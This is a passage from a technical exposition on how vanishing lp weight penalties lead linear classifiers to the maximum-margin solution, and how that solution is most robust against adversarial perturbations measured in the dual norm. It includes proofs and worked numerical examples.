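# Explicit lp regularisation and adversarial robustness: the maximum-margin limit and its boundaries

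## Linear classifiers, small perturbations and weight penalties

Explicit lp regularisation means fitting a model by minimising its loss on the training data plus a penalty on the size of its weights, measured by an lp norm. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep its correct answers when someone deliberately makes a small change to the input. For linear classifiers, the two are mathematically linked. If some linear classifier fits the training data without error, a penalty close to zero leads to the linear classifier that withstands the largest change to its training points. The norm in the penalty determines how the size of that change is measured.

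Weight penalties are of interest partly because they avoid two practical drawbacks of adversarial training, the standard defence against such changes. Adversarial training searches for the worst small change to each training example and fits the model to the altered examples. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, point out that this search takes a lot of computation and that the user must choose the size of the change in advance.

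### Scores, labels and losses

An input x is a list of d numbers, its features: pixel brightnesses, say, or word counts. A linear classifier has one weight wⱼ for each feature and an intercept b, and from these it computes a score:

w·x + b, where w·x = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ

A linear classifier predicts the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The inputs with a score of zero form the boundary between the classes, which is a line when there are two features and a hyperplane in general. Much of the theory treats the constant term b as another weight by giving every input an extra feature that always equals 1, but a penalty on the weights then applies to b too.

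The true label y is also +1 or −1, so the product y(w·x + b), label times score, is positive exactly when the classifier is right. For example, if the training set consists of (2, 1) with label +1 and (−2, −1) with label −1, a classifier with weights (1, 1) and no intercept gives scores of 3 and −3, so label times score is 3 at both points.

Training means choosing weights that make this product large across the data. The obvious target would be the number of mistakes, but minimising that is computationally intractable, as Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009), in *Robust Optimization*, explain, so in practice people minimise a smoother stand-in that falls as label times score rises. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2003), in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, cover three of these. Writing m for label times score, they are:

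- the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−m)), from logistic regression;
- the exponential loss, exp(−m), which underlies AdaBoost, a method that builds one strong classifier out of many weak ones;
- the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), from support vector machines, which look for a boundary with clear space on both sides.

| Label times score | Logistic | Exponential | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.127 | 7.389 | 3 |
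| 0 | 0.693 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.368 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0 |

The logistic and exponential losses are nearly equal when a point is correctly classified by a large margin, and neither reaches zero. The hinge loss is zero for all m ≥ 1.

### Separable data and the runaway weights

Training data are separable if some classifier in the family labels all of them correctly, so that label times score is positive at every point. A single pair of identical inputs with opposite labels makes this impossible. Separability is usually hard to achieve with few features and many points, but it is normal when there are more features than points. Fitting n points exactly means solving n linear equations, w·x = y for each point, in d unknown weights. When d exceeds n, a solution exists if the inputs are linearly independent. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian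 Mixtures* (2021) uses this argument to show that data with d much larger than n are separable with high probability. Rosset and colleagues call separability a mild assumption in very high dimensions, but add that it becomes less likely as the number of points grows.

On separable data, no set of weights minimises the logistic loss. If a classifier labels every point correctly, doubling its weights, along with its intercept if it has one, doubles every score and lowers the loss without changing any predictions. For a point with label times score of 1, the logistic loss is 0.313; multiplying the weights by 2 lowers it to 0.127, by 5 to 0.007, and by 10 to 0.00005. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, and the weights grow without bound (*Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks*, 2021). Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent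 on Separable Data* that the loss has no finite stationary point, because from any finite weights, a step in the direction of a separating classifier lowers it further.

Unlike the previous kind of loss, which has no minimiser, the hinge loss has infinitely many, because every separating classifier reaches zero loss once its weights are large enough but still finite. In both cases, the loss alone doesn't determine which classifier to use.

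The overall scale of the weights does not affect predictions. For example, the weights (1, 1) and (100, 100) give the same decision boundary. Only the direction w/‖w‖ matters, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the limiting direction as the meaningful object on separable data. A sequence of weights converges in direction if w/‖w‖ converges, even if ‖w‖ does not. The sequence (10, 1), (100, 2), (1000, 3), ... converges in direction to (1, 0), although both weights keep growing.

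### Perturbations and the norms that measure them

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ to an input, of size at most ε, that flips the classifier's prediction. The definition is empty until someone says how to measure size. The usual choice is an lp norm,

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σⱼ |δⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

and the norm in this role is the attack norm. Three values of p cover most of the literature, and the set of changes of size at most 1, the unit ball, looks different for each.

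- **l1** adds up the absolute changes. In two dimensions the unit ball is a diamond with its corners on the axes, and in three it is an octahedron. An attacker has one total budget and may spend all of it on a single feature.
- **l2** is ordinary straight-line distance. The unit ball is a disc, or a solid sphere in three dimensions, and no feature has a special role.
- **l-infinity**, the limit as p grows, is the largest single change. The unit ball is a square or a cube with sides parallel to the axes. An attacker may change every feature at once, each by up to the full budget.

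These sizes can differ greatly in high dimensions. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Shifting each by 8/255 of the full brightness range, a common attack size in image experiments, is a change of 0.03 in l-infinity, 1.74 in l2 and 96 in l1. A bound of 0.03 is therefore a very different guarantee in each norm.

The robust radius of a classifier is the largest perturbation size, in a stated attack norm, that changes no correct prediction on the training set. Here the two-point example is useful, because three classifiers that all label it perfectly have different radii. Consider the weights (2, 1). The score at the point (2, 1) is 5. An l-infinity attacker with budget ε lowers both features by ε, which lowers the score by 3ε, so the score hits zero at ε = 5/3. An l1 attacker does best by spending everything on the first feature, which has the heavier weight. That lowers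 the score by 2ε and requires ε = 2.5. An l2 attacker heads straight for the boundary, √5 ≈ 2.24 away. The same arithmetic for the other two classifiers gives:

| Weights | l-infinity radius | l2 radius | l1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | **2.00** | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| (2, 1) | 1.67 | **2.24** | 2.50 |
| (1, 1) | 1.50 | 2.12 | **3.00** |

The bold figures are the best that any linear classifier can do on these two points, and each belongs to a different classifier. So "the most robust classifier" has no meaning without an attack norm. A training method based only on whether the labels are correct does not favour any row over another.

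### Two ways to write the penalty

A penalty on the weights supplies a preference. Rosset and colleagues write the objective as

total loss + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|ᵖ

where λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. They require p to be at least 1, to keep the problem convex, and remark that in practice p is usually 1 or 2. Runaway weights are now impossible, because the penalty eventually grows faster than the loss can fall. Faghri and colleagues penalise the norm itself, λ‖w‖, and average the loss over the points where Rosset and colleagues add it up, which only rescales λ. For p = 1 the two penalties are identical. For p = 2 one is the squared length of the weight vector and the other is the length. For l-infinity only the second form makes sense, and the penalty is λ times the largest absolute weight.

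For p ≥ 1, penalising the lp norm and penalising its p-th power lead to the same set of classifiers as λ varies, which makes it easier to use results proved for only one form. Both penalties correspond to minimising the loss subject to ‖w‖ₚ ≤ r, because capping the norm at r is the same as capping its p-th power at rᵖ. *An Equivalence between the Lasso and Support Vector Machines* (2013) gives both directions of this correspondence for the l1 case. If w minimises the loss plus the penalty for some λ, then w also minimises the loss among all weights whose norm is no larger, since any such weights with a lower loss would also do better in the penalised problem. Conversely, convexity guarantees that for each r there is some λ at which the penalised problem has the same solution. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) states an equivalence of this kind for general norms. Ben-Tal and colleagues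 note the case that matters most here, which is that with the hinge loss, the squared l2 norm and the plain l2 norm produce the same set of solutions as λ ranges over the positive numbers.

The two penalties need different values of λ to give the same solution, though. If a solution has norm r, a coefficient λ on the p-th power acts like a coefficient of λ·p·rᵖ⁻¹ on the norm. In the two-point example with the average logistic loss, λ = 0.01 on the plain l2 norm gives weights of length 2.42, and the squared norm needs λ of about 0.002 to give the same weights. This conversion depends on r, which is unknown until the problem is solved, so *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* considers such equivalences of little practical help in choosing λ. The penalties also differ slightly when λ is large, since a strong enough plain-norm penalty sets every weight to exactly zero, while a squared penalty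 only shrinks them towards zero. Neither difference matters when λ is tiny, because the two coefficients go to zero together.

The penalty path is the set of minimisers traced out as λ falls to zero. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) derives, by comparing the solutions at two values of λ, that for penalties in general the weights never shrink and the training loss never rises along this path. On the two points, cutting the plain l2 coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001 increases the length of the weights from 1.37 to 2.42 to 3.45, and each further tenfold cut would add roughly one unit. The direction stays at (2, 1) because the two points mirror each other. With more varied data, the direction usually turns as λ falls.

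For p below 1, the measure of size is only a quasi-norm and is not convex, so penalising size and capping it are no longer equivalent. *Lp-Regularized Least Squares (0&lt;p&lt;1) and Critical Path* (2013) shows that in least-squares problems the penalised solution stays at zero and then jumps, skipping part of the path that the capped solution follows continuously.

### A question in two steps

Does a weight penalty make a linear classifier robust, and if so, against what? The answer comes from splitting the question.

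1. Which classifier does a penalty select as λ goes to zero? On separable data, and for suitable losses, it is the maximum-margin classifier in the penalty's norm. The margin is the smallest label times score over the training points, divided by that norm of the weights.
2. What attack does that classifier withstand? It has the largest robust radius when the attack norm is the dual of the penalty's norm. The dual of l1 is l-infinity, the dual of l-infinity is l1, and l2 is its own dual.

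On the two points, a vanishing l1 penalty leads to the weights (1, 0), which have the largest l-infinity radius in the table. A vanishing l2 penalty leads to the direction (2, 1). A vanishing l-infinity penalty leads to (1, 1), which has the largest l1 radius in the table.

Different researchers worked out the two steps for different reasons, mostly without an attacker in mind. For the geometry, *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (Mangasarian, 1997) gave a closed formula for projecting a point onto a plane under an arbitrary norm, and used the dual norm to find separating planes. The limit came from statisticians trying to understand boosting, the family of methods that includes AdaBoost. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2003) proved that for a class of losses including all three above, the penalised solutions converge in direction to the maximum-margin classifier whenever that classifier is unique.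 Their companion paper, *Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier* (2004), showed that boosting approximately follows the path of l1-penalised solutions. The 2003 paper also cites Mangasarian's theorem to conclude that the l1 solution maximises the l-infinity distance to the nearest training points. This is very nearly the whole robustness result, but Rosset, Zhu and Hastie were interested in whether such classifiers predict well on new data, which they left open.

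Work on robust optimisation was motivated by measurement error. In one standard test problem that Ben-Tal and colleagues describe, errors of 0.1% in the coefficients could make a supposedly optimal solution miss a constraint by as much as 450% of the required value. In their book, they extend this concern to classification by assuming that each true data point lies somewhere in a ball around the recorded one, and looking for the classifier that separates the largest possible balls. This amounts to minimising the l2 norm of the weights for round balls, or the l1 norm for boxes, subject to label times score being at least 1 for every point. A year earlier, *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) had shown that regularised support vector machines are exactly equivalent to a robust optimisation problem. This result applies to penalties of ordinary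 strength and doesn't require taking a limit.

In 2021, Faghri and colleagues combined the maximally robust classifier from Ben-Tal and colleagues with the vanishing-penalty limit from Rosset and colleagues. They observed that the proof of the limit needs only the convexity of the norm, and concluded that a vanishing penalty in any norm gives a maximally robust classifier against attacks measured in the dual norm. This is one of several corollaries in their paper, much of which concerns optimisers and builds on the discovery by Soudry and colleagues that plain gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the l2 maximum-margin classifier without any penalty.

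## Why the largest margin gives the largest robust radius

Faghri and colleagues prove, for a general attack norm, that a linear classifier's robust radius equals its margin in the dual norm, regardless of how the classifier was trained. The classifier with the largest margin therefore also has the largest robust radius. Their proof adapts an argument from Ben-Tal and colleagues.

### What the worst perturbation does to the score

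Suppose an attacker changes an input from x to x + δ. The score changes by w·δ, which depends on neither x nor the intercept b. If δ may have size at most 1 in the attack norm, the largest possible value of w·δ is, by definition, the dual norm of w:

‖w‖\* = max { w·δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 }

An attacker with budget ε can use ε times any of these vectors, so the score can change by up to ε‖w‖\*. Since δ and −δ have the same size, the attacker can lower the score at a point labelled +1 or raise it by the same amount at a point labelled −1. Either way, the lowest label times score within reach is

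min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y(w·(x + δ) + b) = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖\*

This is an equality because some δ in the unit ball always achieves the maximum. For the lp norms, we can write that δ explicitly.

| Attack norm | Worst perturbation of size ε | Drop in label times score | Matching penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | every feature moves by ε, against its weight | ε × sum of absolute weights | l1 |
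| l2 | each feature moves in proportion to its weight | ε × length of the weight vector | l2 |
| l1 | only the feature with the heaviest weight moves, by ε | ε × largest absolute weight | l-infinity |
| lq, with 1/p + 1/q = 1 | each feature moves in proportion to its absolute weight to the power p − 1 | ε × lp norm of the weights | lp |

The l-infinity and l1 rows generalise the arithmetic from the two-point example. The l2 row is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the last row, for p and q strictly between 1 and infinity, is Hölder's inequality, which bounds w·δ by the lp norm of w times the lq norm of δ. The penalty in the last column is the norm that multiplies ε in the column before it.

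The same calculation gives a standard attack on neural networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that replacing w with the gradient of the loss in the l-infinity case gives the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every input feature by ε in the direction that increases the loss. This shift is exactly the worst perturbation for a linear classifier, but only a first-order approximation to it for a neural network.

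It also means that adversarial training of a linear classifier needs no search for the worst perturbation. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, use the identity to write the logistic loss under l-infinity attacks of size c as

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ + c‖w‖₁))

The attack now appears as an l1 norm of the weights inside the loss, multiplied by the attack size. An ordinary penalty is instead added outside the loss, with its own coefficient λ.

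### Three problems with the same solution

Faghri and colleagues state the equivalence as a link between three optimisation problems over w and b:

1. **Largest robust radius.** Maximise ε subject to yᵢ(w·(xᵢ + δ) + b) > 0 for every training point i and every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
2. **Maximum margin.** Maximise ε subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ ε for every i, and ‖w‖\* ≤ 1.
3. **Minimum norm.** Minimise ‖w‖\* subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every i.

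On separable data with both labels present, a solution of any one of these gives a solution of the others after rescaling.

Start with the robust radius. Its problem has infinitely many constraints, one for each δ, but it is enough to check the worst δ. By the identity above, the constraints reduce to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) > ε‖w‖\* for every i. The weights can't all be zero, since a classifier with zero weights gives every input the same label. So we can divide by ‖w‖\*:

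ε < minᵢ yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) / ‖w‖\*

The right-hand side is the margin in the dual norm, so the robust radius equals that margin. (At exactly this ε, the nearest point lands on the boundary with a score of zero. Faghri and colleagues replace > with ≥ at this stage, which makes no difference to which classifier wins.)

Multiplying w and b by the same positive number scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so we can set ‖w‖\* = 1 without changing the margin. The margin then equals the smallest product of label and score. The maximum-margin problem maximises this same quantity but also allows ‖w‖\* below 1. This doesn't change the solution on separable data, because scaling a separating classifier up until its norm reaches 1 increases every product of label and score.

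The other natural choice of scale sets the smallest value of label times score to 1. The margin is then 1/‖w‖\*, so maximising it means minimising ‖w‖\*, which is the minimum-norm problem. Conversely, if w, b solve the minimum-norm problem, their robust radius is 1/‖w‖\*, and dividing both by ‖w‖\* gives a solution of the maximum-margin problem.

A few features of the result are easy to miss:

- None of the three problems contains a loss function. The winner depends only on the data and the norm.
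- The intercept is absent from the norm because the attacker can't change it.
- It doesn't matter whether the attacker has a budget of ε for each training point or a single ε to share among all of them. One changed prediction is enough to break the guarantee, so an attacker with a shared budget would spend it all on the most vulnerable point.

Faghri and colleagues recommend the minimum-norm form for practical work because it involves neither δ nor ε. It is a linear programme for the l1 and l-infinity norms and a quadratic programme for l2, so standard solvers can handle moderately sized problems.

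The proof starts from an attack norm and derives a norm on the weights. Someone choosing a penalty needs to go from the norm on the weights to the attack norm. This works for every norm on the weights because the dual of the dual norm is the original norm. It fails for lp with p below 1, which is only a quasi-norm, because a dual norm is always a norm.

The same argument applies beyond the lp family. If feature j can change by up to cⱼε, perhaps because the features have different units, the worst perturbation lowers the score by ε Σⱼ cⱼ|wⱼ|, so the matching penalty is a weighted l1 norm. Faghri and colleagues also consider attacks with a limit on the perturbation's largest Fourier coefficient, which measures how strongly a frequency is present. The matching penalty is the sum of the absolute Fourier coefficients of the weights.

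### The radius as a distance

The margin also has a geometric meaning, which comes from Mangasarian. The distance from a point x to the plane where w·x + b = 0, measured in any norm, is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖\*

This agrees with the identity, since a point's distance to the plane is the size of the smallest change that brings its score to zero. The robust radius is therefore the distance, measured in the attack norm, from the boundary to the nearest training point.

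Mangasarian studied a harder problem, which is to minimise the summed distances of the misclassified points to the plane when no plane separates the data. Mangasarian showed that a related decision problem is NP-complete for every lp distance with p above 1, while for l1 distance solving 2n linear programmes in n dimensions is enough. The formulation keeps the weights on the surface of the dual norm's unit ball, and that surface is not convex. For l1 distance it is the surface of a cube with 2n flat faces, which allows one linear programme per face. The maximum-margin problem on separable data avoids the difficulty because, as above, the whole ball can replace its surface.

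### The two-point example in full

The earlier example had the point (2, 1) with label +1 and (−2, −1) with label −1. In the minimum-norm problem, the constraints are 2w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ 1 and 2w₁ + w₂ − b ≥ 1. An intercept helps one point only by hurting the other, so we can set b = 0, and both constraints become

2w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1

In the plane with axes w₁ and w₂, the constraint allows every point on or beyond the line 2w₁ + w₂ = 1. The smallest allowed weights lie where a ball in the penalty's norm, grown from the origin, first touches this line.

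- **l1.** The diamond touches the line with a corner, at (1/2, 0). A unit of weight on the first feature raises the score by 2 and on the second by only 1, at the same cost in norm, so all the weight goes on the first.
- **l2.** The disc touches where the radius meets the line at a right angle, at (2/5, 1/5).
- **l-infinity.** The square touches with a corner, at (1/3, 1/3). Only the larger weight counts towards the norm, so raising the smaller one to match is free.

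These are the directions (1, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 1). The smallest product of label and score is now 1 for all three, so each robust radius is 1 divided by a norm of the weights. The table gives the norm first, then the radius.

| Penalty | Weights | l1 norm → l-infinity radius | l2 norm → l2 radius | l-infinity norm → l1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | (1/2, 0) | 0.500 → **2.00** | 0.500 → 2.00 | 0.500 → 2.00 |
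| l2 | (2/5, 1/5) | 0.600 → 1.67 | 0.447 → **2.24** | 0.400 → 2.50 |
| l-infinity | (1/3, 1/3) | 0.667 → 1.50 | 0.471 → 2.12 | 0.333 → **3.00** |

Each penalty gives the largest radius only in the column for its matching attack. Other values of p give results between these rows. An lp penalty gives the direction (2^(q−1), 1) and a radius of (2^q + 1)^(1/q) against lq attacks. For example, a penalty with p = 1.5 matches l3 attacks and gives the direction (4, 1) with a radius of 2.08.

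No classifier, linear or not, can beat the bold figures. The origin lies halfway between the two points, and its distance from each is the norm of (2, 1), which is 2 in l-infinity, √5 in l2 and 3 in l1. An attacker with that budget can move both points to the origin, where any classifier must give them the same label. Linear classifiers reach these limits on this dataset.

If a linear classifier withstands perturbations of size ε at every training point of a class, it also withstands them at every weighted average of those points. These averages form the class's convex hull, so its robust radius can't exceed half the distance between the hulls of the two classes. The maximum-margin classifier reaches this limit, which can tighten as training points are added.

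### Few weights or equal weights

In the example, the l1 penalty set one weight to zero and the l-infinity penalty made the weights equal. Both tendencies are general, because the l1 and l-infinity versions of the minimum-norm problem are linear programmes, which here have a solution at a corner of the allowed region. With n training points, some l1 solution therefore has at most n non-zero weights, and some l-infinity solution has all but at most n − 1 weights equal in absolute value. With 100 images of 3,072 values each, this l1 solution would have at least 2,972 zero weights, and this l-infinity solution would have at least 2,973 weights of the same absolute value.

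An l-infinity attacker can perturb every input coordinate at once, so the effects of many small weights add up, while perturbing a coordinate with zero weight has no effect. An l1 attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on the coordinate with the largest weight, so it helps if no weight is much larger than the rest.

The differences can be much larger than in two dimensions. Take one strong feature with the value 1 and 100 weak features with the value 0.1, all with the label +1, and add the mirror image with the label −1. The same calculation gives these radii:

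| Penalty | Solution | l-infinity radius | l2 radius | l1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | strong feature only | **1.00** | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| l2 | weights in proportion to the values | 0.18 | **1.41** | 2.00 |
| l-infinity | equal weights | 0.11 | 1.09 | **11.00** |

An l-infinity attacker can defeat the equal-weights classifier by shifting each feature by 0.11, while an l1 attacker would need a total change of 11. *From Approximation to Emergence* has a statistical version of this example, in which one feature nearly always agrees with the label and many others are only slightly correlated with it. Averaging the weak features gives accurate predictions, but an l-infinity perturbation about as large as their average signal can erase that signal.

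The number of features, d, limits how much the wrong penalty can reduce the robust radius. The l1 norm of a vector is at most √d times its l2 norm and at most d times its l-infinity norm, so the l2 solution has at least 1/√d of the best possible l-infinity radius, and the l-infinity solution has at least 1/d. These guarantees are weak when d is in the thousands. In experiments on random separable data, Faghri and colleagues found that each penalty did best against its matching attack, and that the gap grew with the ratio of features to training points.

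### The guarantee covers the training points

All three problems involve only the training points, but the distance formula also applies to a new input, where it gives the exact size of the smallest change that would alter the prediction. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) uses the formula to certify individual predictions of a linear classifier applied to a linear projection of the input. Because the attacker changes the original input, the formula uses the norm of the combined weights of the projection and classifier. Such a certificate shows that a prediction is stable but not that it is correct, since wrong predictions can be equally stable.

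Training with the largest margin doesn't ensure that a new input will have a large certified radius either. In the two-point example, the l1 solution withstands l-infinity changes of up to 2 at both training points, but a new input at (0.1, 3) is only 0.1 from the boundary. The guarantee does extend to inputs near the training data. If the robust radius is R and a new input lies at a distance r < R from a training point with the same true label, the classifier labels the new input correctly and withstands any further change smaller than R − r. Faghri and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints ensure perfect accuracy only near the training set. The robust error, which is how often new inputs fail under attack, depends on the distribution they come from.

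## Why a vanishing penalty selects the maximum-margin classifier

In practice, people train linear classifiers by minimising a loss plus a penalty, whereas the maximum-margin problem contains no loss function. Rosset and colleagues prove that this training leads to the maximum-margin classifier as the penalty goes to zero, provided the loss falls fast enough.

### The theorem and its tail condition

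Write C(m) for the loss at a point with label times score m, and let w(λ) be weights that minimise

Σᵢ C(yᵢ w·xᵢ) + λ‖w‖ₚᵖ, with p ≥ 1

Any intercept counts as one of the weights here. Suppose the data are separable and C never increases as m grows. Suppose also that for some T above zero, possibly infinite,

C(t(1 − η)) / C(t) → ∞ as t rises to T, for every η > 0

Then every limit point of w(λ)/‖w(λ)‖ₚ as λ → 0 has the largest possible lp margin. If only one direction has that margin, w(λ)/‖w(λ)‖ₚ converges to it.

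A limit point is a direction that the normalised weights approach along some sequence of λ values going to zero. At least one exists, because the vectors of norm 1 form a closed and bounded set.

The displayed requirement is the tail condition. It means that the loss at a slightly smaller margin is eventually larger by any factor you like. All three losses from the introduction satisfy it:

- For the exponential loss the ratio is exp(ηt), so T is infinite. With η = 0.1, the ratio is 2.7 at t = 10 and about 22,000 at t = 100.
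- The logistic loss is almost equal to the exponential loss for large t, so the same T works.
- For the hinge loss T = 1. As t rises to 1, the numerator 1 − t(1 − η) tends to η while the denominator 1 − t tends to zero. The squared hinge loss works for the same reason.

A loss such as 1/t fails, since its ratio is always 1/(1 − η).

*Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to neural networks and gives an intuition for it. For a linear classifier with weights of norm R and margin γ, the penalised exponential or logistic loss is roughly exp(−Rγ) plus the penalty on R. At a given R, a larger margin lowers the loss without increasing the penalty.

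### Proof for losses that never reach zero

The proof for infinite T, which covers the exponential and logistic losses, first shows that the norm of w(λ) goes to infinity. It then compares classifiers with the same norm.

The norm ‖w(λ)‖ goes to infinity as λ → 0. To see this, let u be any separating direction with norm 1 and margin m > 0, and scale it to length s = λ^(−1/(p+1)), as Wei and colleagues do. The penalty on su is λsᵖ = λ^(1/(p+1)), which goes to zero with λ. The loss is at most n·C(sm), where n is the number of training points, and this also goes to zero because s goes to infinity. The minimum of loss plus penalty therefore goes to zero. If ‖w(λ)‖ stayed below some fixed bound for arbitrarily small λ, the product of label and score at every training point would also stay below a fixed bound, and the loss would stay above a positive number, contradicting this limit.

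Let u₁ and u₂ be two directions of norm 1 with margins m₁ > m₂ > 0, and scale both to length t. Every point has label times score of at least tm₁ under tu₁, so the total loss of tu₁ is at most n·C(tm₁). The total loss of tu₂ is at least C(tm₂), the loss at the point nearest its boundary. By the tail condition with η = 1 − m₂/m₁, the ratio C(tm₂)/C(tm₁) goes to infinity as t grows. Once the ratio exceeds n, tu₁, which has the larger margin, has a lower loss than tu₂.

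"Large enough" matters here, because the better separator can lose at small norms. Suppose there are 100 points. Direction A puts all of them at a distance of exactly 1 from the boundary. Direction B puts 99 of them at 2 and one at 0.8, so its margin is smaller. The average exponential losses are:

| Norm of the weights | Direction A (margin 1) | Direction B (margin 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | **0.14** |
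| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | **3.4 × 10⁻⁶** |
| 30 | **9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴** | 3.8 × 10⁻¹³ |

B is better until the norm reaches about 23, which is log(100) divided by the difference in margins. By then the single point at 0.8 accounts for practically all of B's loss, so the large margins on the other 99 points no longer help.

To finish the proof, suppose some limit point v had less than the maximum margin. The margin changes continuously with direction, so all directions close enough to v have margins below some fixed m₂ that is less than the maximum. For small λ along the sequence leading to v, the weights w(λ) point in one of these directions and have a very large norm. Replacing them with the maximum-margin direction, scaled to the same norm, would keep the penalty the same and lower the loss, which is impossible because w(λ) is a minimiser.

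The exact form of the penalty matters little in this argument, because its value is the same on both sides of the comparison. Wei and colleagues can therefore prove the result for the logistic loss with any norm, raised to any positive power, as the penalty.

Rosset and colleagues point out that l1-penalised logistic regression, the l1-penalised support vector machine and boosting with the exponential loss therefore all converge to an l1 maximum-margin classifier, although they approach it quite differently.

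### The hinge loss gets there at a positive λ

With the hinge loss the weights don't run away, since a finite classifier can already have zero loss. The proof therefore has to change, and it becomes shorter. Let w\* be a solution of the minimum-norm problem. Its label times score is at least 1 at every point, so its hinge loss is zero. Since w(λ) does at least as well as w\* on the penalised problem,

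hinge loss of w(λ) + λ‖w(λ)‖ᵖ ≤ λ‖w\*‖ᵖ

It follows that ‖w(λ)‖ is never larger than ‖w\*‖, and that the hinge loss of w(λ) is at most λ‖w\*‖ᵖ, which goes to zero as λ does. Any limit point of w(λ) then has zero loss and a norm no larger than ‖w\*‖, so it solves the minimum-norm problem and has the largest margin. *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) uses this argument for general continuous losses that have minimisers. Rosset and colleagues give a longer proof for finite T. They show that the smallest product of label and score tends to T, and then that a direction with a larger margin could reach T with a smaller norm.

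Unlike the exponential and logistic losses, the hinge loss gives the exact maximum-margin classifier at any sufficiently small positive λ, not only in the limit λ → 0. This follows from the formulas in *Iterative regularization in classification via hinge loss diagonal descent* (Apidopoulos, Poggio and colleagues, 2022) for the total hinge loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖₂². The dual of this problem has one variable per training point, confined to the interval from −1/λ to 0. The dual of the minimum-norm problem is identical except that the variables have no lower bound. The interval widens as λ falls, and once it contains the minimum-norm dual's solution, the two problems have the same answer.

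In the two-point example from the earlier sections, (2, 1) with label +1 and (−2, −1) with label −1, the weights stop changing once λ falls to 10. Above 10 they are (4/λ, 2/λ), and at every λ of 10 or less they are exactly (2/5, 1/5).

A similar threshold exists for every norm. Take the average hinge loss plus λ‖w‖, and let γ be the largest margin, so that ‖w\*‖ = 1/γ. Because the minimum-norm problem is convex with linear constraints, it has multipliers αᵢ ≥ 0, adding up to 1/γ, such that for every w

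‖w\*‖ ≤ ‖w‖ + Σᵢ αᵢ(1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ) ≤ ‖w‖ + (n/γ) × average hinge loss

Each multiplier limits how much the norm can fall when the corresponding constraint is relaxed. Letting one point fall short by one unit reduces the norm by at most 1/γ, and so the penalty by at most λ/γ, but adds 1/n to the average loss. If λ < γ/n, the loss always rises by more than the penalty falls, so the penalised solution is exactly a maximum-margin classifier. With 100 points and a largest margin of 1, this holds for any λ below 0.01.

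If the penalised solution has zero hinge loss on the training data, this proves that λ was small enough, even if you don't know γ. The solution then satisfies all the constraints of the minimum-norm problem, and by the inequality at the start of this subsection, its norm is as small as possible.

In *The Entire Regularization Path for the Support Vector Machine*, Hastie, Rosset and colleagues (2004) compute the solutions for every value of the cost parameter, with essentially the same amount of computation as fitting one support vector machine.

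### How slow the limit is for the exponential loss

For losses that never reach zero, the equal-norm comparison also gives a rate. Take the average exponential loss plus λ‖w‖. Let R be the norm of w(λ), γ(λ) its margin, and γ the largest possible margin. The nearest point alone contributes exp(−Rγ(λ))/n to the average loss of w(λ). The maximum-margin direction, stretched to norm R, has an average loss of at most exp(−Rγ) and the same penalty. Since w(λ) is a minimiser,

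exp(−Rγ(λ))/n ≤ exp(−Rγ), and so γ − γ(λ) ≤ (log n)/R

For the logistic loss, the same steps give (log 2n)/R once the classifier labels every point correctly.

This would be a perfectly good rate if R grew quickly as λ fell, but it doesn't. Stretching the maximum-margin direction to length s gives an objective of at most exp(−sγ) + λs, which is smallest at s = log(γ/λ)/γ. The minimiser w(λ) can't do worse than this, so

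R ≤ (log(γ/λ) + 1)/γ

For a bound from below, imagine moving w(λ) a small distance in the maximum-margin direction. Each label times score rises by at least γ per unit of distance, so the loss falls at a rate of at least γ times its current value. By the triangle inequality, the penalty rises at a rate of at most λ. At a minimum the fall can't outweigh the rise, so the average loss of w(λ) is at most λ/γ. The nearest point contributes exp(−Rγ(λ))/n to that loss, which gives

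Rγ(λ) ≥ log(γ/(nλ))

Since γ(λ) can't exceed γ, R is at least log(γ/(nλ))/γ. Both bounds grow like log(1/λ)/γ, so dividing λ by 1,000 adds only about 6.9/γ to the norm.

For example, if n = 100, γ = 1 and λ = 10⁻⁶, the leading term gives R ≈ 13.8, and (log n)/R allows a gap of about 0.33, a third of the best margin. The exact inequalities put R between 9.2 and 14.8, which guarantees a margin of at least 9.2/14.8 = 0.62, so the gap is at most 0.38. Halving the estimate of 0.33 requires squaring λ, to 10⁻¹². Reducing it to 0.01 requires R ≈ 460 and λ ≈ 10⁻²⁰⁰.

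These figures are bounds, and the true gap may be much smaller. In the two-point example it is zero for every λ small enough to give non-zero weights, because the points mirror each other. But the dependence on log(1/λ) is real, as another small example shows. Take the point (1, 0) with label +1 and the point (0, −2) with label −1, with the total exponential loss and the squared l2 penalty. The two weights then satisfy separate equations,

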